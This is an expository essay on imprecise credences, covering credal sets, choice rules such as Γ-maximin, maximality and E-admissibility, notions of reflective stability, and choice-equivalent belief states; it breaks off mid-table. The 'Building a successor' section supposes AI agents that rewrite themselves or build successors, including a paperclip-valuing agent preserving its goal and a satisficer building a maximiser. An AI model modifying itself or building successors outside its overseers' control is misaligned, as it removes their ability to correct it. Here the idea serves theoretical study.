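# Imprecise credences and choice rules that are stable under reflection

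## Beliefs as sets of probabilities, and rules for choosing with them

Imprecise credences are degrees of belief that no single number captures. Standard Bayesian theory gives an ideally rational agent one exact probability for every proposition it can consider. Many philosophers, statisticians and economists think the evidence usually doesn't support such exactness, so they represent the agent's beliefs with a set of probability functions. Representing beliefs this way is fairly easy, but choosing with them is harder because the functions can disagree about which option is best. Several conflicting rules exist for making such choices. A further question is whether any of these rules is stable under reflection, meaning that an agent could think hard about its beliefs, its later choices and the rule itself, and still endorse choosing that way.

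### Credence, expected utility and conditionalisation

A credence is a degree of belief, which philosophers write as a number from 0 to 1. In an example from Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities*, someone who knows only that a pack of cards is complete and well shuffled should have a credence of 6/52 that the top card is a red picture card. On the standard theory, a rational agent's credences form a probability function, which means that no credence is below 0, a proposition true in every possible state of the world gets 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

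Credences bear on action through expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities across the possible states of the world, weighted by how probable each state is. Writing EU(o, p) for the expected utility of option o under probability function p, and u(o, s) for the utility of o in state s:

EU(o, p) = the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × u(o, s)

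Mahtani gives the example of an agent walking home from work who can stop to buy milk or go straight home. Stopping takes a little time and has utility 9 whatever is in the fridge. Going straight home has utility 10 if there is already milk and 5 if there isn't. If the agent's credence that there is milk is 0.5, stopping has expected utility 9 and going straight home has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so an agent who maximises expected utility stops to buy milk. The two options have equal expected utility at a credence of 0.8.

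Agents learn by conditionalisation. When an agent learns E and nothing else, its new credence in any proposition H is its old conditional credence in H given E, which is p(H and E) divided by p(E). Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.2 in E, 0.5 in H, and 0.18 in both together. When it learns E, its credence in H rises to 0.18/0.2, or 0.9.

### From one probability function to a set

All of this requires a single probability to start from, and sometimes no single probability looks right. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object is toothpaste? There are no statistics on such bags, and no obvious symmetry to reason from. One might answer with a range, say from 10% to 80%.

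The philosopher James Joyce argues for sets of probabilities by distinguishing the balance of evidence (which way it points, and how far) from its weight (how much of it there is). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a version of the argument with two coins. An agent knows that the first coin is fair and has watched a hundred tosses come up heads about half the time. It knows nothing about the bias of the second coin. Symmetry leads an agent with precise credences to assign 0.5 to heads for both coins, so the same number represents a great deal of evidence about the first coin and none about the second. Joyce would have the agent keep every probability function that its evidence does not exclude. These functions all give heads a probability of 0.5 for the first coin, but for the second they cover every value from 0 to 1.

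On his view, even a smarter agent with the same evidence would be wrong to settle on a sharp number for the second coin. Elga quotes him as saying that imprecise credences "are the proper response to unspecific evidence".

Defenders of precise credences reply that a single probability function already records the difference between the coins in its conditional credences. One more head barely changes the credence of an agent who is sure that the coin is fair. If an agent's credence is instead spread evenly over all possible biases, a single head raises its credence in heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. The example shows that one function can store the information, but the reply doesn't support a preference for betting on the fair coin at the same stakes, since the two bets have equal expected utility whatever the conditional credences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry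 points out that making this preference rational would take a departure from expected utility as large as the move to sets. The entry also warns against treating the width of a range as a measure of how little evidence there is, because two reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave an agent with plenty of evidence and a wide range.

Elga himself rejects the whole idea and holds that perfect rationality requires sharp credences, on the strength of an argument about sequences of bets.

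The functions that survive Joyce's test form the agent's credal set (Isaac Levi's term; many philosophers use Bas van Fraassen's word "representor"). Even people who like the idea disagree about how wide the set should be. Roger White formulated, but did not accept, a strict requirement called the chance grounding thesis, which says that an agent's credences should cover every chance that its evidence leaves open. Joyce prefers a weaker demand, which applies only when that range of chances is all the relevant evidence the agent has. The two demands differ in Mahtani's example, where a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, but the coin was drawn at random from a bag in which every coin with chance v of heads has exactly one partner with chance 1 − v. The strict thesis still requires the full spread from 0.2 to 0.8, while Joyce's version allows a credence of exactly 0.5.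 Other writers permit imprecision but never require it.

Besides unspecific evidence, ignorance of how propositions are connected can lead to a set of probabilities. An agent might have a credence of 0.6 in X and 0.7 in Y and no idea how the two are connected. Probability theory then confines the credence in both together to the range from 0.3 to 0.6, and choosing any particular figure in that range amounts to guessing the connection. Disagreement within a group can also lead to a set. Suppose one expert gives X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, a second expert gives each of them 2/3, and both experts regard X and Y as independent. Averaging the two opinions gives X and Y a probability of 1/2 each, but gives their conjunction 5/18, where independence would require 1/4. The average therefore contains a correlation that neither expert believes in. A set containing both experts' probability functions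 avoids this.

### What the set represents

Each probability function in the set assigns exact probabilities, but the agent's credences can be inexact. Mahtani reconciles the two by holding that whatever is true of every function in the set is true of the agent. Suppose the propositions are that snow will fall in London on some distant New Year's Day, and that it will fall there on the following Midsummer's Day. If every function gives the first proposition a probability of 0.4 or less, the agent has a credence of no more than 0.4 in it. If every function gives the first a higher probability than the second, the agent is more confident of the first. Where the functions disagree, the question has no answer, so if they give New Year snow different probabilities, the agent has no exact credence in it, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

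Susanna Rinard, in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, applies supervaluationism, a general theory of vague language, to the credal set. A vague sentence, such as one calling someone bald, is determinately true if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. Each function in the credal set is one way of making the agent's beliefs precise, so whatever all the functions agree on is determinately true of those beliefs. Writers on the subject also commonly describe the functions as members of a committee who jointly make up the agent's mind.

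Here, a set of probabilities represents the beliefs of an agent who has no exact credence, not one who has an exact credence but can't report it. The philosopher Isaac Levi (1999) insists on this distinction in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*. Strict Bayesians also use sets of probabilities, but for them the set is a rough measurement of a judgement that is numerically exact. Levi is concerned with agents whose judgement is indeterminate. He uses "imprecise" only for the rough measurements, but most later writers also use it for indeterminate judgements, as in the term "imprecise credences".

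An agent's beliefs are represented by the whole set of probability functions, not just by the range of values the set gives each proposition. Suppose an agent's credence in H ranges over [0.3, 0.7], meaning every number from 0.3 to 0.7 inclusive. Its credence in not-H then has the same range. Although 0.7 is in both ranges, no function in the set assigns 0.7 to both propositions, since each function's values for H and not-H add up to 1. Reducing the set to intervals loses relations of this kind, and much of the discussion of learning depends on them.

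The agent updates its credal set pointwise. When it learns E, it drops any function that gave E probability 0 and conditionalises each of the others on E. The results form its new credal set. For example, suppose the agent with [0.3, 0.7] in H runs a test, and every function in its set gives a positive result probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false. After a positive result, the function that began at 0.3 gives H a probability of 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), about 0.63, and the one that began at 0.7 gives it 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), about 0.90. The new range is roughly [0.63, 0.90], which is higher and narrower than before. Evidence can also widen a range, an effect called dilation that has caused considerable problems for the approach.

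### Six rules and one decision

In the milk example, suppose the credence that there is some at home ranges over [0.5, 0.9]. Going straight home then has an expected utility between 7.5 and 9.5, while stopping at the shop has 9. Some functions in the set favour stopping and others favour going straight home. Maximising expected utility doesn't determine a choice here, because going straight home has no single expected utility.

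The agent still has a lower and an upper expected utility for each option. If P is the credal set, low(o) is the smallest value of EU(o, p) over all p in P, and high(o) is the largest. For these values to exist, P has to include its boundary, as Troffaes (2007) assumes in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*. He also assumes that P is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in P is also in P. The two experts above are a reason to hesitate about convexity in general, but with a single proposition H it just means that the credences form an unbroken interval. Utilities are precise throughout, and the agent's choice doesn't affect which state obtains.

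A choice rule takes a credal set and a set of options and returns the options that the agent may choose. In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Bradley adds the modest requirement that applying the rule again to the options it returned should remove nothing further. He also distinguishes a strong reading of the output, on which every permitted option is as good as any other, from a weak reading, on which the rule has only removed options with a definite flaw and the remaining ones may be good in different ways.

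The six rules below give different results on a very small problem. The agent's credence in H ranges over [0.3, 0.7], and it must take one of three options with these utilities:

| Option | If H | If not H | Expected utility when p(H) = p | low | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | p | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 − p | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

*Interval dominance* rejects an option o if some rival o′ has low(o′) > high(o), meaning that the rival's worst case is better than o's best case. Here the highest low is c's 0.45, and no option has a high below that, so the rule permits all three. The blog post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* calls this rule "Global Dominance". Henry Kyburg discussed a much stricter rule, which permits an option only if its worst case is at least as good as the best case of every option. In this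 example it would permit nothing.

*Γ-maximin* permits the options whose low is highest. (Statisticians use Γ for the set of probability functions.) The lows are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.45, so the agent must take c. One can think of the rule as a game against an opponent who, after the agent has chosen, picks the function in P that is worst for the agent.

The *Hurwicz rule* scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases, λ × low(o) + (1 − λ) × high(o), and permits the options with the highest score. The weight λ is fixed between 0 and 1, and each value gives a different rule. With λ = 1 the rule is Γ-maximin, and with λ = 0 it is Γ-maximax, which ranks options by their best cases alone. Options a and b both score 0.7 − 0.4λ and c scores 0.45 for every λ, so the rule permits only a and b when λ is below 0.625, all three when λ is exactly 0.625, and only c when λ is above it.

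*Maximality* rejects an option o only if a single rival o′ has EU(o′, p) > EU(o, p) for every p in P. Here, option a beats c only when p is above 0.45, and b beats c only when p is below 0.55. Option a beats b when p is above 0.5, and b beats a when p is below 0.5. No option beats another for every p in P, so maximality permits all three.

*E-admissibility*, which goes back to I. J. Good and Levi, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility, ties included, on at least one p in P. Option a is best when p is above 0.5, and b is best when p is below 0.5. When p is exactly 0.5, a and b tie with an expected utility of 0.5, which is still higher than c's. The rule therefore permits a and b but rejects c, even though c has the best worst case.

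Rinard starts from the same calculations but holds that if an option is permissible on some functions in the set and not on others, it is indeterminate whether the agent may choose it.

The *midpoint rule* comes from Elga, who describes it to criticise it. The agent evaluates bets as if its credence were the midpoint of its range. The midpoint of [0.3, 0.7] is 0.5, which gives a and b an expected utility of 0.5 each and c 0.45, so the rule permits a and b. For bets on a single proposition, it always agrees with the Hurwicz rule at λ = 1/2, because expected utility is then linear in p. With more than two possibilities, the midpoints need not add up to 1. An agent who knows nothing about a three-horse race has the range [0, 1] for each horse, so the midpoints add up to 1.5, and the rule would need some further instruction.

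If the credal set contains only one function, low and high coincide and all six rules reduce to maximising expected utility.

The rules also differ over a and b, which look perfectly balanced. If c is removed and the prize on a is raised from 1 to 1.01, an agent that had been indifferent between a and b would now choose a. Γ-maximin, the Hurwicz rule and the midpoint rule all give this result, because each assigns every option a single score, so any small bonus breaks a tie. Under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, the agent may still choose either option, since b remains far better if the probability of H is 0.3. Philosophers take this insensitivity to small improvements as the mark of options that the agent cannot compare, as opposed to options that it finds equally good.

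### A larger example

Interval dominance and maximality give the same result on the three options above, but they differ in an example from Troffaes. In it, a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, and the agent chooses among six gambles. Troffaes does not apply the midpoint rule or the Hurwicz rule. The last column includes both, with λ = 1/2 for the Hurwicz rule.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | low | high | Permitted by |
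|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility, midpoint, Hurwicz |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | interval dominance, maximality, Γ-maximin |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | interval dominance |

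Gamble 1 has a higher expected utility than gamble 6 at every probability of heads below 0.75, which covers the entire credal set, so maximality rejects gamble 6. Interval dominance permits gamble 6 because it compares only the ranges of expected utility, and the two gambles' ranges overlap almost completely. Gamble 5, like c earlier, has the best worst case but does not have the highest expected utility at any probability.

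Troffaes proves that the pattern is general. Every E-admissible option is maximal, because if an option comes first on some function, no other option does better on every function. Every maximal option o survives interval dominance, because an option whose worst case exceeded o's best case would do better than o on every function. Whatever Γ-maximin selects is also maximal, because an option that did better on every function would have a better worst case. But the Γ-maximin choice need not be E-admissible, as c and gamble 5 both show.

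He first discards any option if some rival does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Bradley shows why with an example in which the credence in heads ranges over all of [0, 1]. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and a second pays £1 if the next ten tosses all do. The second bet is plainly worse, but the two have equal expected value on the probability functions that make heads certain or impossible, so without the first step the second bet would count as E-admissible.

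### The order of the quantifiers

Maximality and E-admissibility are easy to confuse, and with reason, because their definitions use the same ingredients. Stated as conditions for permitting an option o, they are:

- Maximality: for every rival o′ there is some p in P with EU(o, p) ≥ EU(o′, p).
- E-admissibility: there is some p in P such that, for every rival o′, EU(o, p) ≥ EU(o′, p).

Only the order of "for every rival" and "there is some p" has changed. Under maximality the agent may answer each rival with a different probability function. Under E-admissibility one function has to answer all of them at once. (It is the difference between "everyone has a mother" and "someone is everyone's mother".)

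Option c is maximal but not E-admissible. It is maximal because its value of 0.45 is better than a's 0.4 at p = 0.4, and better than b's 0.4 at p = 0.6. To be E-admissible, c would have to do at least as well as both a and b at a single p. No p satisfies this, because c does at least as well as a only when p is at most 0.45, and at least as well as b only when p is at least 0.55.

With only two options, the two rules agree. Each option has one rival, so both conditions require only some p in P on which o does at least as well as that rival. Both rules therefore permit both options when the choice is between a and c, or between b and c. E-admissibility rules out c only when a and b are both available. Bradley gives a case with the same structure, in which the sure option pays 0, each of the two bets wins 10 or loses 5, and the agent has no information about the coin.

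The rules also coincide, as Troffaes notes, when the agent can randomise freely among its options. The agent can toss a separate, fair coin and take a on heads and b on tails. The expected utility of this mixture is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever the probability of H. The mixture therefore has higher expected utility than c on every function in the set, so maximality rejects c too.

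## What it means for a choice rule to be stable under reflection

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers all ask whether an agent would stand by its way of choosing after thinking it through, but they mean at least five different things by this. An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another, so it makes little sense to ask whether a rule such as E-admissibility is stable without specifying the standard.

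### Self-recommendation

An agent can use its choice rule to decide which choice rule to use. In *On choosing how to choose*, Richard Pettigrew (2023) calls a rule self-recommending if it then permits its own selection, and self-undermining if it doesn't.

Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which decision it will face. A picking strategy assigns an option, or a lottery over options, to each decision that might come up. A strategy is worth whatever the option it picks turns out to be worth. Choosing a strategy is then an ordinary decision under uncertainty, so the agent can apply its choice rule to it. Whether the rule is stable depends on how it treats strategies that pick only options it permits. In a lecture handout, *Choosing from a point of view* (2025), Pettigrew calls a rule strongly self-recommending if it permits all of these strategies, weakly self-undermining if it forbids some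 of them, and strongly self-undermining if it forbids them all.

His example is a bet that pays £10 if a tennis player wins, offered at a price that is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10. Suppose an agent with credence p in a win chooses as someone with credence q would, buying whenever the price is below £10q. It expects to gain 10pq − 5q² pounds, which is highest when q = p. With a credence of 1/3, the agent expects to gain about 56p by using its own credence and about 42p by using a credence of 1/2. It would therefore let another expected-utility maximiser with a credence of 1/3 decide for it, but not one with a credence of 1/2.

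Pettigrew proves that maximising expected utility always recommends itself in this way, provided the agent's choice doesn't affect which state obtains. Results for rules that use credal sets are more mixed.

Stability matters because, Pettigrew argues, a self-undermining rule can't be correct. A correct rule forbids only what is irrational, and a self-undermining rule forbids its own use. If such a rule were correct, using it would be irrational, but it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use the correct rule. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2025), Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek borrow a comparison from David Lewis, who imagined a consumer magazine that rates a rival magazine a best buy and itself unacceptable.

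Passing the test shows much less about a rule than failing it does, because a useless rule can pass. For example, a rule that permits every option in every decision also permits its own use.

### Dynamic consistency

Suppose an agent starts by comparing whole plans and judges one best. Each plan specifies what to do at every later point, depending on what the agent has learnt by then. The agent is dynamically consistent in that situation if its rule still permits the next step of the chosen plan at every point the plan could lead to.

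The classic failure, which Pettigrew credits to the economist Strotz, involves no uncertainty. Someone values a sum of money by dividing it by one plus the number of days they must wait for it. They can have £100 in 30 days or £110 in 31 days. Today the first is worth 100/31, about 3.2, and the second 110/32, about 3.4, so they plan to wait for the £110. On the thirtieth day, the £100 is worth 100 and the £110 only 55, so they take the £100, even though their beliefs haven't changed.

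An agent can also abandon a plan because it has learnt something. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, discuss a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, the plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, and the plan to refuse has one of 0. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that maximises expected utility on its updated credences refuses. Pettigrew's proof doesn't cover this case, because the predictor's payment depends on what the agent would choose.

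### The Reflection principle

Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle (1984) is about credences alone. Write p₀ for the agent's probability function today and p₁ for its function tomorrow. The principle is that, for any proposition A about the world and any function q the agent might have tomorrow:

p₀(A, given that p₁ = q) = q(A)

It follows that today's credence is the average of the credences the agent might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose an agent has an exact credence of 0.5 in H and is about to run a test that has a 0.8 probability of a positive result if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. The agent will end up at 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, and the average is 0.5. If it were sure to end up at 0.8 whatever the result, its credence should already be 0.8.

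The Reflection principle has well-known exceptions, and Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* lists forgetting, tiredness, brainwashing and drugs among them. Someone who knows that a drug will make them certain by midnight that they can fly would have to be certain of it now to obey the principle. They should violate it, and should probably also lock the balcony door as a precaution. Maximising expected utility on their present credences requires locking the door, so there is nothing wrong with their choice rule. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent can obey the Reflection principle perfectly and still drop its plan.

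Spohn keeps van Fraassen's principle for changes that the agent regards as favourable, such as learning, and adds the reverse principle for unfavourable ones, so an agent who has forgotten something should defer to its earlier credences. His *Reflective choice* (2025) extends the idea to decisions, with a rule that depends on how favourable the agent judges the changes it foresees in its own beliefs and preferences. The principle can be written in more than one way for credal sets, and Molinari (2024) compares the two main versions.

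### Building a successor

AI researchers mean self-approval more literally. An AI system might be able to rewrite its own code or build a replacement, and its designers would like to know which of its properties would survive. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time like tiles across a floor. They define this in terms of trust. An agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later self. Trust is always relative to a particular list of possible modifications.

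A stricter standard is reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think the same way in that respect. If it merely approves of such successors, it is reflectively consistent. (The vocabulary isn't settled. In Demski's *Seeking collaborators*, "reflective consistency" is another name for the tiling problem as a whole.)

The difference matters for a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, building another satisficer has an expected utility of 12, and building a maximiser has an expected utility of 15. Both options meet the threshold, so the satisficer approves of a successor like itself but may build the maximiser instead. An agent that values only paperclips will build only successors that value only paperclips, so it is reflectively stable in its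 goal. The rule that permits everything is even less stable than the satisficer's, because an agent using it may build any successor, even though the rule passed the test of self-recommendation.

Self-recommendation also differs from reflective stability in what counts as a consequence. The value of a picking strategy depends only on what it picks, but rewriting oneself can have other effects. For example, an agent may well accept a fortune to replace its way of reasoning, however good that reasoning was. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is "fair", meaning that an agent's payoffs depend on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. Even in a fair environment, an agent that expects to face counterfactual mugging has a reason to modify itself before the coin is tossed, because its later self would refuse to pay.

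### Belief states that survive being noticed

The fifth notion applies to a belief state rather than a rule. Some facts depend on what the agent believes about them, so noticing its own credence can give the agent evidence against that credence. A belief state is undermined if an agent that notices it is in that state ought, for that reason, to be in a different one. It is not undermined if taking that into account leads the agent back to the same state.

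Suppose a tightrope walker knows that her chance of getting across is 0.4 plus half her credence that she will, because confidence helps. If her credence is 0.6, she can work out that her chance is 0.7, which undermines her credence. If her credence is 0.8, her chance is also 0.8, so noticing her credence gives her no reason to change it. All of this is true whichever choice rule she uses.

A stable numerical credence does not always exist. Campbell-Moore, in *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021), looks for "non-undermining indeterminate epistemic states" in situations that others have presented as challenges for rationality. She adapts a method from theories of truth that accommodate paradoxical sentences such as "this sentence is false" by allowing truth to be indeterminate.

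### The argument from arbitrariness

Part of the appeal of imprecise credences is the hope that they make choice more stable than a single probability function can. People who hold this hope seldom spell out their reasoning, but it comes to something like this:

1. After reflecting on its evidence, an agent may find several probability functions equally defensible.
2. If the agent acts on just one of them, its choice rests on a pick that the evidence doesn't support.
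3. Further reflection may undo an unsupported pick.
4. If the agent acts only on what all the functions agree on, it makes no such pick, so there is nothing of that kind to undo.

In *Permissive epistemology doesn't imply precise credences / completeness / non-cluelessness*, DiGiovanni bases much of his own case for imprecision on the related premise that "we shouldn't arbitrarily narrow down our beliefs".

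It is hard to deny that evidence sometimes leaves several credence functions equally defensible. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Nobody's evidence about the weather favours that number over nearby ones. General principles, such as spreading credence evenly over the possibilities, don't always single out one function either. Suppose we know only that a 100 km drive took between one and two hours. Spreading credence evenly over the possible times gives a probability of 1/2 that it took less than an hour and a half, but spreading it evenly over the possible average speeds, from 50 to 100 km/h, gives 2/3. We also can't simply adopt the beliefs that perform best. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that, on any clear meaning of good performance, this test either allows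 a very wide range of beliefs or relies on substantive assumptions of its own.

But a permissivist can accept all of this and still have a precise credence. Permissivists think the same evidence can make several different attitudes reasonable, so an agent could reasonably have a credence of 0.5 or 0.6. Some of their opponents respond that the evidence requires a single attitude, the credal set containing all these precise credences. Castro and Hart (2019) criticise this response in *The imprecise impermissivist's dilemma*, and even if each precise credence would be reasonable, it certainly doesn't follow that only the whole set is. DiGiovanni answers that permissivism doesn't make precision the default either. That seems right, but the credal set is then only one reasonable state among several, and we need some other reason to prefer it.

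Picking an option without a reason to prefer it isn't always bad in itself, at least in action. Someone facing a shelf of identical tins of soup has to take one. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, counts picking as one of four ways to decide when reasons don't settle the choice, along with randomising, deferring and judging. One might still think that beliefs are different, because they are supposed to be based on evidence.

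In *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue that accuracy, at least, gives an agent no reason to avoid such a pick. They judge a belief state by the guesses it permits when the agent has to choose between propositions. A guess is forbidden only if the agent is more confident of some alternative. If the agent's credences are imprecise, this means that every function in its set gives that alternative a higher probability. Suppose the agent must guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. With a credence of 0.4 in rain it may guess only heads, but with a range of [0.3, 0.7] it may guess either. An agent with a credence of 0.4 would consider it a mistake to widen to the range, because it would then be permitted to guess rain, which it considers less likely than heads. An agent with the range would not consider it a mistake to narrow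 to 0.4, because the function that assigns 0.4 is already in its set, and on that function the guesses permitted at 0.4 are at least as probable as any others. On this view the agent may narrow its beliefs without new evidence, but may not widen them.

Whether narrowing is also harmless in practice depends on the choice rule. In the earlier choice between a, b and c, an agent with the range [0.3, 0.7] for H must take the safe option c under Γ-maximin. If it narrowed to a credence of 0.7, it would take a instead, and a's worst expected utility over the original set is only 0.3. An agent that uses Γ-maximin therefore has a practical reason not to narrow its beliefs. An agent that uses E-admissibility has no such reason, because any option that is best on one function in the set was already permitted.

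### Whether a fixed pick is stable too

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that reflection may undo the pick. Consider an agent that began with the range [0.3, 0.7], settled on 0.6 for no reason, and now has a credence of 0.6. By the calculation for the tennis bet, using 0.6 looks better to this agent than using any other credence. If it conditionalises on what it learns, it will satisfy the Reflection principle. It will also carry out its plans and have no wish to replace itself, at least where nobody is predicting its choices or paying it to change. And unless H depends on what the agent believes, noticing that its credence is 0.6 gives it no evidence about H. The same would be true if it had settled on 0.4.

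An arbitrary pick can be stable if the agent sticks to it. Spohn's work on reflection lends some support to this. He holds that a change of credence made without good reason must look unfavourable to the agent. An agent with credence 0.6 should therefore distrust a future self whose credence has drifted to 0.4 overnight.

Reflection could still dislodge the pick in one way. Builes and colleagues describe Delia, whose evidence supports a credence of 0.1 in intelligent life on other planets, but who would enjoy believing in it. Suppose accuracy is closeness to the truth, and one belief state is more accurate than another only if every credence function in the first is closer to the truth than every function in the second. Delia then has no accuracy-based reason not to widen her credence to [0, 1], and once she has, no such reason not to narrow it to 0.9. If this were the right way to compare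 accuracy, reflection could dislodge any precise credence, including one that the evidence fully supports. Builes and colleagues take the example as a reason to reject this way of comparing belief states, and it seems unlikely that anyone would accept Delia's reasoning just to make arbitrary picks unstable.

The step's remaining objection is that the agent lacks grounds for its exact credence. If the agent remembers picking 0.6 arbitrarily, it can't explain why its credence isn't 0.4. That may well be a defect, and DiGiovanni's premise is best understood as a norm against it. But an agent can lack grounds for a belief without being under any pressure to change it. Anyone who accepts the norm has a reason to prefer the credal set, and that reason would be just as good if the arbitrarily picked credence never changed.

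But an agent that picks a new credence for each decision can make trades that guarantee a loss. If it uses 0.3 today, it will sell a £1 bet on H for 35p. If it uses 0.7 tomorrow, it will buy the same bet back for 65p, losing 30p whether or not H is true. This is a reason to pick one credence and keep to it, as a permissivist with a precise credence already does.

### What all the functions agree on

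The other half of the argument, that an agent can avoid picking by acting only on what its functions agree on, often fails because they don't agree on enough. In the choice between a, b and c, a ranks ahead of b on some functions and behind it on others, and the agent still has to pick an option. It need not pick a probability function, since it can take a without coming to believe that H is likely, or fall back on considerations that have nothing to do with H. But a series of such picks can produce the same sure loss as the bets at 35p and 65p, and avoiding this takes some coordination between decisions. Pettigrew and colleagues find that the popular rules for credal sets often require the agent to pick options exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with a single probability function would.

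An instruction to act on what is common to all the functions doesn't settle whether to follow E-admissibility or maximality. Every function ranks some rival above c, so E-admissibility rejects c, but no single rival ranks above c on every function, so maximality permits it. The agent also needs a set of functions before it can look for what they have in common. Carr (2019) therefore objects, in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, that the imprecise view faces the same worries about arbitrariness that motivated it.

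## When different belief states call for the same choices

Carr's objection would matter less if the exact contents of a credal set made no difference to what the agent may choose. Suppose an agent has consulted two experts, who give H probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and can't decide whether its credal set should contain only those two values or the values in between as well. If both sets permit the same options in every decision, the agent can leave the question open. This suggests that we could make choice more stable by grouping belief states that call for the same choices and letting the choice rule depend only on the group.

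### Choice-equivalence

An equivalence relation is reflexive (everything bears it to itself), symmetric (if x bears it to y, then y bears it to x) and transitive (if x bears it to y and y bears it to z, then x bears it to z). Being born in the same year is an example. Such a relation sorts things into equivalence classes that don't overlap, in this case one for each year of birth.

Two credal sets are choice-equivalent, for a given rule and class of decision problems, if the rule permits the same options under both sets in every problem in the class. Formally, P and Q are choice-equivalent if C(P, A) = C(Q, A) for every A in the class, where C(P, A) is the set of options the rule permits when the credal set is P and the available options are A.

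"Choice-equivalent" isn't a standard term, and its definition combines ideas from work on choice functions, which take a menu of options and return some of them. The underlying question has already been studied. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues ask when two convex sets of probabilities "lead to all the same admissible options" under a given rule, and compare Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility in this respect. A similar idea appears in infra-Bayesianism, an approach developed by AI researchers for agents that prepare for the worst environment in a set. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* lists among its aims collapsing "secretly equivalent" sets and finding a canonical form for each equivalence class.

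Whether two belief states are choice-equivalent depends on the class of decision problems as well as the choice rule. Suppose two agents both have an exact credence of 0.5 in H, but one thinks that a certain test for H gives the right answer 80% of the time and the other thinks the test is uninformative. They are choice-equivalent for bets on H alone, but not if the class includes bets on whether the test will give the right answer, since the first agent would pay up to 80p for a £1 bet that it will and the second only 50p. From here on, the class includes every choice among finitely many options unless a narrower class is specified.

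### Sets with the same convex hull

The convex hull of a credal set contains all the functions in the set and every weighted average of them. The two-function set {0.3, 0.7} has the whole interval [0.3, 0.7] as its hull.

Replacing a set with its hull makes no difference under Γ-maximin or maximality. An option's expected utility on an average of two functions is the same average of its expected utilities on each, so it can't be lower than both. The worst case over the hull is therefore the worst case over the original set, and Γ-maximin ranks options only by their worst cases. If one option does better than another on both functions, it also does better on every average of them, so maximality rejects the same options.

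Two sets with different hulls are never choice-equivalent under these rules, at least if the sets include their boundaries. One hull contains some function q that lies outside the other, so some bet has negative expected utility on q but positive expected utility on every function in the other set. An agent with that other set must take the bet under either rule, whereas an agent whose hull contains q must refuse it under Γ-maximin and may refuse it under maximality.

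So for sets that include their boundaries, Γ-maximin and maximality have the same equivalence classes. The two rules still recommend different choices within each class, as in the earlier choice between a, b and a sure 0.45.

Whether a range of probabilities includes its endpoint can affect which choices are permissible. Schervish and colleagues show this with a range for H that runs from 0.4 to 0.75 but excludes 0.4. The agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 if H is true and a sure payment of 0.4. Every function in the set gives the bet a higher expected utility, so maximality requires the agent to take it. If the range included 0.4, maximality would permit the sure payment too. Γ-maximin permits both options in either case, because the greatest lower bound on the bet's expected utility is still 0.4. An agent that follows maximality may therefore have to decide whether its range includes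 its endpoint, and it's hard to imagine any evidence that could settle this.

Some rules have much larger classes of choice-equivalent belief states. For bets on H, the Hurwicz rule with λ = 1/2 agrees with the midpoint rule, so [0.3, 0.7], [0.4, 0.6] and an exact credence of 0.5 are all choice-equivalent.

### Why E-admissibility has smaller classes

Under E-admissibility, adding the functions in between can change what the agent may do. Suppose a pays 1 if H is true and b pays 1 if H is false, as before, but c now pays 0.6 either way.

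| Option | Expected utility at 0.3 | at 0.5 | at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
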